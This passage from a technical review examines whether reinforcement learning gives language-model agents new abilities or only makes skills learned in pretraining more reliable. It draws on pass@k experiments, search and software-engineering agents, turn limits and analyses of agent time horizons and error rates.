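On single functions and pairs, the RL-trained model's lead in pass@k shrank with more attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found in mathematics. On five nested functions, the lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the crossing curves come at least partly from benchmarks that base models could already mostly solve, where RL provided little incentive to learn anything new. Before RL on pairs, more than half of the model's answers to triples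 ignored the nesting. Afterwards none did, and the most common error was a mistake within a single function.

The skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. RL on the string task raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35% in a model that had separately learned the basic Countdown skills, but a model without those skills failed completely.

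Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, sorted Countdown solutions by the shape of the expression and found that RL also improved performance on shapes absent from training. This is evidence against the worry that RL merely teaches models to keep going for longer, because longer answers alone would not explain the improvement. However, the models remained weak on expressions with most of their nesting on the right.

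Other studies agree that practice has to include combinations. *OMEGA* (2025) reported that RL on separate mathematical skills often raised each above 69% but rarely helped with problems that needed both, and Yuan and colleagues point out that nothing in that training rewarded combining them. A later study by He and colleagues found the same pattern with data structures such as search trees, where RL on single operations did little for sequences of operations, while RL on sequences generally helped with both. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, extended the string task and measured accuracy on unseen chains of four functions. A model trained with SFT on chains of three solved 4.8%. RL on single operations raised this to 14.8%, and RL on chains of three raised it to 42.6%.

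The effect also appears with existing problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two of them so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 69% accuracy after RL on these pairs, compared with 40% after RL on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%.

### Experiments that control pretraining

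Llama's pretraining data included a great deal of code with nested function calls, so RL may only have amplified a pattern from pretraining. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) raises this objection and avoids it by training a small model from scratch. The model was pretrained only on rules that expand a letter into a string or contract the string back into the letter. In RL, it had to contract a long string to a single target letter within 256 tokens. Applying one contraction at a time took too many tokens on the harder problems, so the model needed shortcuts that were not in its pretraining data. For example, if "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", the model can go from "bae" to "a" in one step.

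On the two hardest of five levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, it solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts. Single contractions dominated its early successes, and valid shortcuts overtook them only after about 12,500 training iterations, so a shorter run would have missed much of the effect. RL gave a similar result with a larger model, Qwen3-4B, which had first been trained with SFT on single simplifications of logic circuits. Of 160 circuits too long to simplify step by step within the token limit, the RL-trained model solved 57 within 16 attempts, while the model before RL rarely solved any within 1,024. The RL-trained model also correctly applied a shortcut that training had never required on seven of nine circuits.

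The token limit makes these problems artificially hard. With a higher limit, the starting models might have solved many of them step by step. RL added a shorter procedure, which is a real skill but perhaps not what people imagine when they hear that RL overcame a limit set by pretraining.

The same experiments suggest why rejection fine-tuning falls behind. It improved faster than RL at first, then leveled off. It copies everything in a successful attempt, including steps that were useless or wrong, whereas GRPO also uses the failures. Take any habit that may appear in an attempt, and a group of *G* attempts with *n* successes. With pass/fail rewards, the push that GRPO gives the habit is proportional to

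k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

where *k⁺* is the number of successes that contain the habit and *k⁻* the number of failures that do. Suppose two attempts out of eight succeed, and a pointless command appears in one success and five failures. The result is 1/2 − 5/6, or −1/3, so GRPO discourages the command, while rejection fine-tuning would teach the model to repeat it. This partly answers the complaint that GRPO gives credit to every token in a successful run.

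Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, used controlled pretraining to find out when RL helps. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems of 2 to 10 operations, then ran RL at four levels of difficulty. An answer counted only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses. On problems of up to 10 operations, RL improved accuracy on single attempts but never the share solved within 128 attempts. RL on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model sometimes solved, raised the share solved within 128 attempts both at that level and at 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed. The gains reached 42 points but vanished when the RL problems were too hard.

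Zhang and colleagues call the productive range the model's "edge of competence". They found that practice at one level made the next one reachable, which supports the main assumption behind curricula. They recommend repeatedly selecting problems that the model fails on one attempt but solves within several, which would turn training into a self-paced curriculum. They did not test that full loop, so how far it could improve a model is unknown.

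### When RL fails to teach combination

Some attempts to get the same effect have failed. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) used SFT to teach an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to do arithmetic with relabeled numbers, then used RL on problems that chained three to five parts. RL improved performance substantially when SFT had included two-part chains, but not at all when SFT had included only single problems, even though the model had the separate skills. They say this is in tension with the result of Yuan and colleagues. A likely explanation is that Yuan and colleagues began RL with two-part problems, which their model could sometimes solve, while this model had to start with longer chains.

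*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested this explanation fairly directly with two operations on five-digit strings, moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. Three small models learned each operation almost perfectly. Some versions were then trained on 100 or 300 examples of the operations combined, and every version received the same RL. The table gives the share of 150 new combinations that each model solved within 64 attempts, before and after RL.

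| Combined examples seen before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 18% → 48% | 63% → 99% | 7% → 32% |
| 300 | 89% → 100% | 99% → 100% | 53% → 97% |

Without combined examples, only Gemma improved, although the two models that learned nothing had also scored zero before RL. Gemma's training logs showed that before RL it had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of those six only once, that is about one success in 20,000 attempts, and RL raised its single-attempt success rate to 48%. So RL can work even when success is very rare at first, although 2 in 100 million is thousands of times rarer.

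*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) reports the most serious negative result. Models were asked to write programs that transform grids of numbers. After SFT on one-operation programs, RL produced no two-operation programs. SFT on 250 two-operation examples raised success within 64 attempts to about 34%. RL on top of SFT added about 2 points at 64 attempts, nothing detectable at 256 or more, and no ability to write programs with three or four operations. Examples whose two operations could be replaced by one taught the models almost nothing. For instance, flipping a grid horizontally and then vertically is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees.

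The difference may be due to the prompts. Yuan and colleagues named the functions and gave their order, so the model had to learn to follow a plan. Ma and Anand gave only inputs and outputs, so the model had to work out a plan from 119 possible operations. An agent with a vague bug report is more like Ma and Anand's model, which is a reason for caution about applying the string results to agents, although an agent can also run part of a plan and see what happens.

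### RL teaches combination, earlier training supplies the parts

Most of these results fit an intermediate view that RL can teach a model to combine skills, but earlier training has to supply them. Qu argues that whether RL creates new abilities depends on what the starting model can do. If the model already produces whole solutions in a feasible number of attempts, RL makes them reliable but barely changes the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. If the model has the component skills but rarely combines them, RL can teach it to do so, as long as a few attempts earn a reward. If a component skill is missing, RL stalls, and the model needs more mid-training or SFT first.

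Studies find fairly consistently that RL adds less when earlier training left out skills the task needs. Zhang and colleagues varied how much of the pretraining data covered a second type of story problem, always in its simplest form. When the share was zero or 0.1%, RL could not extend the model's skills to that type, but at 1% it extended them even to problems of 20 operations. When Kong and colleagues left four functions out of SFT, accuracy after RL on unseen combinations of three functions was 36%, compared with 55% when SFT had covered every function. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that models taught only one of two ways to solve their problems never discovered the other through RL, while models taught both learned when to use each and scored above 95%.

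What counts as a part is less clear. In the experiments of Abdulsalam and colleagues, the model needed to have seen contractions follow one another during pretraining, not just many isolated ones, so the necessary parts included short sequences as well as single steps. Qu found models that failed an operation in isolation but used it correctly inside longer solutions. This ambiguity weakens the intermediate view, because after any failure of RL someone can say that a part must have been missing. Qu proposes measuring the parts before RL begins, but he has not yet shown that this predicts more than counting the starting model's full successes.

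Applied to agents, this view would reconcile the two arguments about data, since the web supplies the parts, such as commands and patches, and RL could teach the model to combine them over a hundred turns. These controlled experiments cannot establish whether the view holds for agents, because in nearly all of them the model wrote its solution without interacting with an environment. He and colleagues also ran a small study on tool-calling benchmarks, which gave preliminary evidence that practice on single skills transfers poorly there too.

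### Observations on which the positions disagree

The two main positions predict different results for real agents. The intermediate view predicts the results in the right-hand column when the base model has the component skills, and those in the middle column when it lacks them.

| Observation | If pretraining sets the limit | If RL teaches new skills |
|---|---|---|
| Many attempts, with the same tools and number of turns | The base model catches up with the RL-trained agent | The gap persists or widens on tasks with many dependent steps |
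| Improvement on long tasks | Fewer errors per step account for all of it | RL-trained agents also recover and change plans in ways the base model practically never does |
| Stage at which a skill first appears | Pretraining, mid-training or imitation, with RL making it reliable | RL, on tasks that the model failed after every earlier stage |
| Desktop control | RL stalls until developers add recorded demonstrations | Practice in live environments makes up for scarce recordings |
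| Tasks longer than the context window | Performance falls at a length that RL cannot change | RL teaches agents to keep notes or summaries and carry on |
| Growth in time horizons | It follows improvements in base models | It speeds up when developers expand RL, even on an unchanged base model |

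## Whether a base model catches up when given many attempts

If pretraining sets the limit, a base agent should catch up with its RL-trained version after enough attempts, as base models usually do in mathematics. Researchers have tested this with agents only a few times, nearly always starting from an instruction-tuned model that they call the base. These tests therefore measure whether RL adds anything to pretraining and instruction tuning together, so "starting model" is a more accurate term. The RL-trained agent usually keeps its lead, but some of the leads are small, and no test goes past 128 attempts.

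### Why more attempts cannot replace more turns

Zhai and colleagues use pass@(k,T), the probability that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds when each attempt has at most *T* turns. It is calculated with the same formula as pass@k. At T = 0, the agent has to answer from memory, and the measure is the same as ordinary pass@k.

Suppose the question is where the architect of a town hall was born, and the model doesn't know who the architect was. A search for the town hall returns a page with the architect's name, and a search for that name returns the birthplace. With T = 1, the agent has to guess the birthplace after the first search. Independent attempts share no memory, so even with a thousand attempts at T = 1, each one starts from nothing, makes one search, and guesses.

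Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, prove that a model without a tool can need exponentially more attempts than a model with it. Suppose a solution depends on a tool's output, which is a random string of *m* bits. A model with the tool can call it, while a model without it has to guess, which multiplies its chance of success by 2^(−m). With 20 bits, a solution that the first model finds half the time would take the second about two million attempts. This is a good reason to compare the starting model and the RL-trained model with the same tools, but the theorem is about access to a tool and doesn't show that RL adds anything.

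Real questions are also much easier to guess than random strings. In the experiments by Zhai and colleagues, the starting model answered 67 of 100 two-step questions within 64 attempts using a single search, and using up to five searches raised that by only about ten, to 77. A single search was presumably sometimes enough because the model already knew one of the two facts, or because its first query happened to bring up the second page.

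### Search questions with the same training data

Zhai and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model. Their search questions came from HotPotQA, where each question requires facts from two Wikipedia articles. Comparison questions, such as which of two bands formed first, name both things the agent needs to search for. Sequential questions are like the one about the architect. The search tool returned the best match from only ten paragraphs, two of which contained the evidence.

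The researchers trained one copy of the model with SFT on 200 ideal trajectories, which they built from the dataset's notes on where the evidence was. They trained another copy with GRPO on the same 200 questions, allowing up to five searches per attempt and rewarding only the exact answer. They tested all three models on 100 new questions of each type, and on 100 mathematics problems without the search tool.

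| Test | Attempts | Starting model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Mathematics | 64 | 84% | 89% | 84% |
| Comparison questions | 1 | 19% | 40% | 28% |
| Comparison questions | 64 | 82% | 85% | 86% |
| Sequential questions | 1 | 36% | 27% | 34% |
| Sequential questions | 64 | 77% | 73% | 81% |

On sequential questions, where each search depends on the last, the RL-trained model did slightly worse than the starting model with one attempt, matched it at about four, and answered four more questions correctly at 64. Yue and colleagues found the reverse in mathematics, where the RL-trained model was ahead with few attempts and the starting model was ahead with many. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expands what an agent can do on sequential questions, and that on simpler tasks it mostly behaves as earlier work predicts.

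The data support a weaker claim. The RL-trained model answered five sequential questions that the starting model never answered, and it never answered one that the starting model did. If the two models were equally good, each of those six questions would be equally likely to favor either model, and a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1, in either direction, would occur about 22% of the time. The researchers' resampling gives overlapping ranges of 2 to 8 for the gains and 1 to 5 for the losses.

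The comparison questions are also evidence against the gain being specific to sequential tasks. RL gained five of them and lost one, the same as on the sequential questions, although Zhai and colleagues describe the expansion as small in one case and substantial in the other. Together, the two types give ten gains and two losses, and chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time. That is modest evidence for a small gain on search questions in general, although the combined test was not planned. The RL-trained model also led on sequential questions, 71 to 67, when each attempt allowed only one search, so what it had learned did not depend on being able to search a second time.

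The lead was not very stable either. A checkpoint from 150 steps earlier answered 78 sequential questions, only one more than the starting model. A second RL run, with a bonus for novel searches, also reached 78 before a hardware conflict cut it short. Neither model's score had leveled off by 64 attempts. Between 16 and 64 attempts, the starting model's score rose by almost 10 points and the RL-trained model's by 12. If the starting model answers a question 1% of the time, it has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts, so some of the five new questions could well be ones it can answer, but only rarely.

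The mathematics result provides little evidence about the ceiling, because the RL did not include mathematics. It shows that training on search did not harm mathematics performance. Zhai and colleagues treat it as a replication of the earlier finding, but replicating that finding would require RL on mathematics.

The comparison between RL and SFT is stronger. The RL model answered nine sequential questions that the SFT model missed, and the reverse happened once. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. This goes against the prediction that imitation adds new abilities while RL mainly adds reliability. Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference to the learning signal because both models trained on the same questions. But SFT used one demonstration per question and took about 12 minutes, while RL took 55 hours and used about 16,000 of the model's own attempts.

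The demonstrations were also very uniform. In 64 attempts at a question, the SFT model produced about 15 different search sequences on average, against 40 for the starting model and 46 for the RL-trained one. An agent that repeats the same searches gains less from extra attempts. The result is good evidence against imitating a narrow template, but the prediction was about imitating a stronger agent, whose trajectories would vary much more.

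### What RL changed in the search agent

To find out where the improvement came from, Zhai and colleagues also had the starting model score 200 of the RL-trained agent's successful trajectories, and measured its perplexity separately on the search queries and the reasoning. Perplexity was 2.07 on the queries and 3.08 on the reasoning, so the starting model gave the reasoning tokens lower probability on average. They infer that RL mainly changed how the agent uses what it finds rather than what it searches for.

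Their figures for the SFT model make this doubtful. The perplexities on its trajectories were 2.73 and 3.93, nearly the same ratio. Reasoning is probably just harder to predict than a short query made of names from the question, however the model was trained.

In another test, they took the searches and results from one model's successful attempt, removed its reasoning, and had each model answer from the search results. If RL had mainly improved reasoning, the RL-trained model should have done better with the same search results. The four combinations of source and answering model scored between 13.0% and 14.8% on about 80 questions each, so they differed by only one or two questions.

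The five questions that only the RL-trained agent answered are more informative. On all five, the starting model found the first page, which contained the name it needed. It then reworded the first question, wrote a query that was too specific, or picked the wrong name. The RL-trained agent began with a nearly identical search but copied the right name directly into its next step. This seems to fit the intermediate view, in which the model has the component skills and RL teaches it to combine them, but five questions from one training run are weak evidence.

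Zhai and colleagues describe the mechanism as reweighting, "without meaningfully enlarging the underlying strategy set". That fits poorly with their statement that RL let the model answer questions the starting model could not answer in any number of attempts, because the starting model would eventually have used the same strategies too. Reweighting is compatible with the narrower result for 64 attempts.

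### Five other environments, and tighter turn limits

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, ran a broader comparison with up to 128 attempts per task. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which appear to be already post-trained, since Alibaba adds "Base" to the names of its pretrained-only models. The comparison covered five environments. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent submits a program, sees which unit tests fail and revises it. In FrozenLake, it has to cross a grid without falling into a hole. BFCL tests calls to software tools, InterCode-SQL tests database queries, and Terminal-Bench consists of realistic command-line tasks.

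The RL-trained agents stayed ahead of their starting models in all five environments as the number of attempts grew. Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern with two RL algorithms besides GRPO, with a vision-language model on FrozenLake, and, on DeepCoder-MT, with a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Because the results are consistent, chance is a much less likely explanation for them than for five questions in one experiment.

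The size of the lead depends heavily on the turn limit. The table gives pass@8 for Qwen3-8B before and after GRPO, with all or part of the full turn limit allowed. The full limit is 70 turns in FrozenLake, 24 in BFCL and 10 in the other two.

| Environment | A quarter of the turns | Half of the turns | All turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 34.0% → 31.9% | 49.5% → 58.8% | 58.5% → 78.0% |
| DeepCoder-MT | 42.8% → 31.5% | 51.6% → 54.5% | 56.8% → 66.5% |
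| BFCL | 4.8% → 3.8% | 23.2% → 27.5% | 37.8% → 45.0% |
| InterCode-SQL | 29.8% → 27.0% | 34.9% → 40.5% | 40.8% → 49.4% |

With a quarter of the turns, RL made the agent worse in every environment. Some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks are impossible in so few turns, but that can't explain the reversal. It also occurs in DeepCoder-MT and InterCode-SQL, where every turn is a complete submission and a perfect agent could succeed on its first. Zhu and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to RL improving the agent's recovery from errors, which helps only if the agent has turns left.

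Testing only with the tight limit would suggest that RL had narrowed what the agent can do. But the reversal seems to come from training with plenty of turns, and is not an inevitable effect of RL. When Zhu and colleagues varied the turn limit during training and told the agent what it was, the trained agent beat the starting model in all four environments with a quarter of the turns. In DeepCoder-MT it scored 45.5%, compared with 42.8% for the starting model and 31.5% after ordinary RL. With all turns available, it did at least as well as the agent trained with ordinary RL.

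The starting model's best turn limit may differ from the RL-trained model's. On Zhai and colleagues' comparison questions, the starting model answered 32% correctly on a single attempt with two searches but only 19% with five. It could have stopped early, but evidently did not use the extra turns well. With two searches each, the starting model scored slightly higher than the RL-trained one (32% to 30%), so RL's lead on single attempts disappeared. A fair test should therefore report each model's best result across several turn limits, as well as the results at a shared limit.

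RL makes other agents more efficient. *AgentRL* (2025) reports that in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, 68% of runs with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct ended because the agent had reached its limit, compared with only 7% after RL. Asked to put a saltshaker in a drawer, the starting model failed all four attempts. It repeatedly issued commands without the required tool call and kept returning to the cabinets instead of trying the countertops. Searching in the wrong place looks like a lack of skill, but a more forgiving scaffold could have fixed the invalid commands without any training.

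The sampling settings in the study by Zhu and colleagues may also favor RL. At every token, the evaluation kept only the most likely options that together made up 90% of the probability. It also used a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even likelier. A command that the starting model would otherwise begin 5% of the time may then never appear, however many attempts the model gets. The RL-trained model had the same settings, but RL had already made useful commands likely enough to be kept. During training, the models sampled from the full distribution. Running the starting model that way, with several hundred attempts, would better test whether the gap lasts.

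### Software agents and larger models

Software engineering is a good domain for testing whether a base model catches up, because models rarely solve its tasks by lucky guessing. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct in stages and measured its success on SWE-bench Verified after each stage.

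| Stage | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.4% | 31.0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 20.5% | 43.0% |
| First round of RL | 35.7% | 54.6% |
| Second round of RL, with a longer context and twice the turns | 39.0% | 58.4% |

The final agent's lead over the starting model is about 27 points with ten attempts, almost the same as with one. But the starting model's main problem was badly formatted commands. Rejection fine-tuning, which left out the turns with format errors, addressed this and accounts for 12 of the 27 points. The second round of RL also changed the context length and the turn limit, so the cleanest measure of RL's effect is the first-round model's lead over the fine-tuned model. That lead shrinks only slightly, from about 15 points with one attempt to 12 with ten.

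Larger gaps can close on this benchmark. Golubev and colleagues also tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which solved 22.8% of the tasks with one attempt and 58.4% with ten, where it matched their final agent. Because gpt-oss-120b is a different model with its own RL training, the result is not direct evidence about pretraining. But it shows that a 16-point lead on single attempts can disappear by ten, and that ten attempts are enough to detect this when it happens.

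*SWE-Master* (2026), which trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with SFT and then RL, comes closest to showing full convergence. RL raised the model's single-attempt score on the same benchmark from 57.8% to 61.4%. When the agent made eight attempts and a selection method chose which to submit, the SFT version scored 70.2% and the RL version 70.8%. The selection method can reject a correct patch, so these scores may understate pass@8, and the gap in pass@8 could be larger or smaller than 0.6 points. RL's single-attempt lead was also only 3.6 points to begin with. One plausible explanation is that SFT had already taught the model most of what RL would have, whereas the model in the study by Golubev and colleagues started out weaker and had more left to learn from RL.

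How an agent reaches successful attempts during RL also affects coverage. *Agent-RLVR* (2025) compared two RL-trained software agents, one of which had received guidance on its training tasks. The guided agent did better with one attempt, and its lead grew as the number of attempts rose to 32. This supports the idea that standard RL is limited by how rarely an agent succeeds on the tasks it most needs to learn from. But the guidance came from outside the model, so the gain can't be attributed to RL alone.

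Evidence from larger models is suggestive but less direct. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes RL on a coding agent with about a trillion parameters. Both the agent's average score and its best-of-K score (the best result among K attempts) rose during training, and Cursor concludes that RL did more than reweight a fixed pool of solutions. In the longer run by Yue and colleagues, reliability rose but coverage fell. Cursor's agent never trained on the same problem twice, which may have helped it avoid that loss of coverage.

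Best-of-K can rise even if RL only reweights what the starting model can already do. If RL raises the success rate on a task from 1% to 10%, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts rises from 8% to 57%, but the starting model would also reach 57% with about 84 attempts. A rise in best-of-K therefore shows expansion at the chosen K, but not whether the starting model would catch up at a larger K.

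Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a finished coding model of similar size, on 1,700 tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of very hard command-line tasks, the model solved none of 66 before this training and five afterwards. It had only one attempt per task each time, so the result doesn't establish that the training added a new ability. A model with a 3% chance on every task would solve none of the 66 about 13% of the time, but would solve about 86% of them if given 64 attempts at each.

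The starting model's failures on another benchmark make this possibility more plausible. On DeepSWE, which asks for new features in existing software, its median failed run passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one case it missed only one of 20 requirements, because it defined two functions in the wrong place. A model that fails so narrowly might well get everything right on another try. Mehta and colleagues say that RL taught the model a way of finishing work rather than domain knowledge, which it largely had already.

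### Lucky successes and the missing boundary

With enough attempts, a model will get some answers right by luck. If a question asks only for an architect's country and 20 countries are plausible, 64 random guesses among them will include the right one 96% of the time. This luck helps the weaker model most, which pushes the models' success rates closer together as attempts increase.

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports a similar pattern in single-turn tasks for a mathematics and coding model. RL's advantage over SFT on AIME 2025 fell from 8.3 points with eight attempts to 1.2 with 128, which the paper attributes to the small range of possible answers. On LiveCodeBench V6, a coding benchmark, RL still led by 5 points with 128 attempts. Random guessing among the 1,000 possible AIME answers would have only a 12% chance of finding the right one in 128 attempts, so it can't be the whole explanation.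 But a partly correct solution narrows the range, which makes a guess much more likely to succeed.

Search questions are especially easy to get right by luck. Without searching, Zhai and colleagues' SFT model got 67 of 100 comparison questions right within 64 attempts, while the starting model got six. These questions often name both candidate answers, so a model that guesses between them will usually be right within a few tries. The starting model could presumably have done the same, but it rarely gave a bare answer when it couldn't search. A gap of 61 questions can therefore come mostly from a difference in how often the models guess.

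A high pass@k on a tool benchmark is weak evidence that an agent can use its tools if the agent can also succeed without them. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) tested agents that work with images and found that their scores often changed little, and occasionally improved, when they could not run their tools.

More attempts would reduce the uncertainty about rare successes, but no number of them would reveal a true boundary. Wu and colleagues point out that no text has zero probability. The same holds for the commands in a trajectory, and the environment responds to a command the same way whichever model issued it. With unrestricted sampling, the starting model would therefore eventually reproduce any trajectory that the RL-trained agent completes within *T* turns.

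RL cannot reinforce what the model never samples, which sets a practical limit during training. For the desktop agents in *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), this limit applied mainly to successful calls to the harder tools. The researchers trained on 74 tasks that the starting model solved between 10% and 90% of the time in trial runs. Golubev and colleagues likewise removed tasks that their agent had never solved. This filtering makes training efficient, but it also biases these studies toward finding that the base model catches up when given many attempts, because the RL concentrates on tasks that the starting model already has a reasonable chance of solving.

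A finite experiment can still measure how many attempts the starting model needs to match one attempt by the RL-trained agent. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct solved 31% of tasks in ten attempts, while the final agent solved 39% in one. After rejection fine-tuning, the model solved 43% in ten attempts, slightly more than the final agent's single attempt. Even this comparison overstates the weaker model's usefulness outside a benchmark, where there may be no hidden tests to identify a correct attempt and an agent cannot always undo a mistake such as deleting the wrong database.

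## Whether long-horizon skill is only a lower error rate per step

RL-trained agents usually keep a lead over their starting models, which looks like evidence of a new skill. Someone who thinks pretraining sets the limit could reply that the model learned every part of a long task in pretraining, and that RL only makes each step slightly more reliable. These small gains compound over a long task, so together they look like a new ability.

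The earlier calculation for a 50-step task works for any length. If a model gets each of *n* steps right with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability p^n. Setting this equal to 0.5 and solving for *n* gives the 50% horizon in steps:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

The horizon is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 138 at 99.5%, and 277 at 99.75%. The second gain in accuracy is half the size of the first, yet both double the horizon. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) concludes from this formula that tests of short tasks can make progress appear to slow while the length of task a model can finish still grows exponentially.

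The improvement would also be hard to see in individual steps. To tell an error rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, a researcher would need to check roughly 5,000 steps from each model. On a 138-step task, the same two models would succeed 25% and 50% of the time, a difference that a few dozen runs could reveal. This view would therefore explain why a base model can look competent at every step but still fail at the whole task. It also fits the finding that very small RL updates can do almost as much as full fine-tuning, since making a model slightly more reliable might not take much information.

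As Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, the formula assumes that every step is independent and equally reliable, and that the agent never corrects a mistake.

### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied a similar model to data from METR, an organization that evaluates AI agents. METR had run agents on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and had estimated how long each task takes a human. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of that human working time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

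success = 0.5^(t/h)

where *t* is the human time for the task and *h* is the agent's half-life, which is the same as its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a one-hour half-life would finish 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

If this is right, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 32%, of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%. Ord considered this within the margin of error. Of six agents, the half-life curve fit some better than METR's curve did and others worse. Without a formal test, Ord judged the two curves about equally good overall, even though the half-life curve has one adjustable parameter and METR's has two.

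Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. Humans seemed to do better. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time at that length. People may fix more of their mistakes, or the data may have mixed people of different ability.

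In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had used a more flexible curve, the Weibull:

success = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

With *k* = 1, the risk of failure per minute is constant, and with *k* below 1 it falls as the task goes on. Every model had a *k* below 1, typically about 0.6, and the human value was about 0.37. With *k* = 0.6, an agent would finish 35% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, rather than the 25% expected if the risk were constant. As models improved over the years, *k* hardly changed. The improvement came from a larger λ, which lowers the risk by the same proportion at every point in the task. This is close to what the deflationary argument predicts, but developers were changing pretraining and RL together, so the pattern can't show what RL contributed.

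It may not show what happens inside a task either. Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of 160 minutes. The risk of failure is constant within each task, but the agent finishes 58% of all 20-minute tasks and 45% of all 40-minute tasks, so the first 20 minutes seem to eliminate 42% of attempts and the next 20 only 23% of the remainder. The risk appears to fall because the longer tasks the agent finishes are mostly easy. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves the general result that no curve of METR's type, and no Weibull curve, can rule out a risk that rises during each task, however good the data.

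Zhao uses repeated runs of the same task to test whether the risk of failure changes during a run. If the risk is constant, succeeding twice at a 30-minute task is as likely as succeeding once at a 60-minute task with the same risk per minute. Succeeding twice is less likely if the risk falls during a run, because both runs have to get through the riskier early minutes, and more likely if the risk rises. Zhao found no clear evidence of falling risk for any model in METR's data. In METR's earlier data release, the evidence pointed to rising risk for all five of the strongest models. Results from the later release were mixed, and when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of ten strong models showed a clear rise.

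These results assume, among other things, that repeated runs are independent and that longer tasks are not also harder per minute. A rising risk might mean that errors cause more errors, or only that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs for it. Zhao concludes that telling these explanations apart requires testing the same task at several lengths.

### Errors that lead to more errors

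Sinha and colleagues built a task of this kind. The prompt gives the model a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. Each turn supplies one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The model doesn't need outside knowledge or need to plan, so any failure is one of execution.

They tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them write out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half the runs to contain a mistake. The models were also nearly perfect, even over many turns, when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of numbers.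 They struggled to keep the total while doing both, so accuracy on the separate parts was a poor predictor of accuracy on the combined task.

Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, so one wrong total did not make later turns count as wrong. To find the cause of the decline, they replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a perfect history, accuracy was somewhat below its starting level, which they attribute to the length of the text. The more errors they put in the history, the further accuracy fell. They use the term self-conditioning for this effect, in which a model that sees its own mistakes becomes more likely to make new ones.

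Larger models handled length better, but not errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no mistakes, but still got worse when it did. This may be because a model trained to predict text continues the pattern in its context, so earlier wrong answers make another one more likely.

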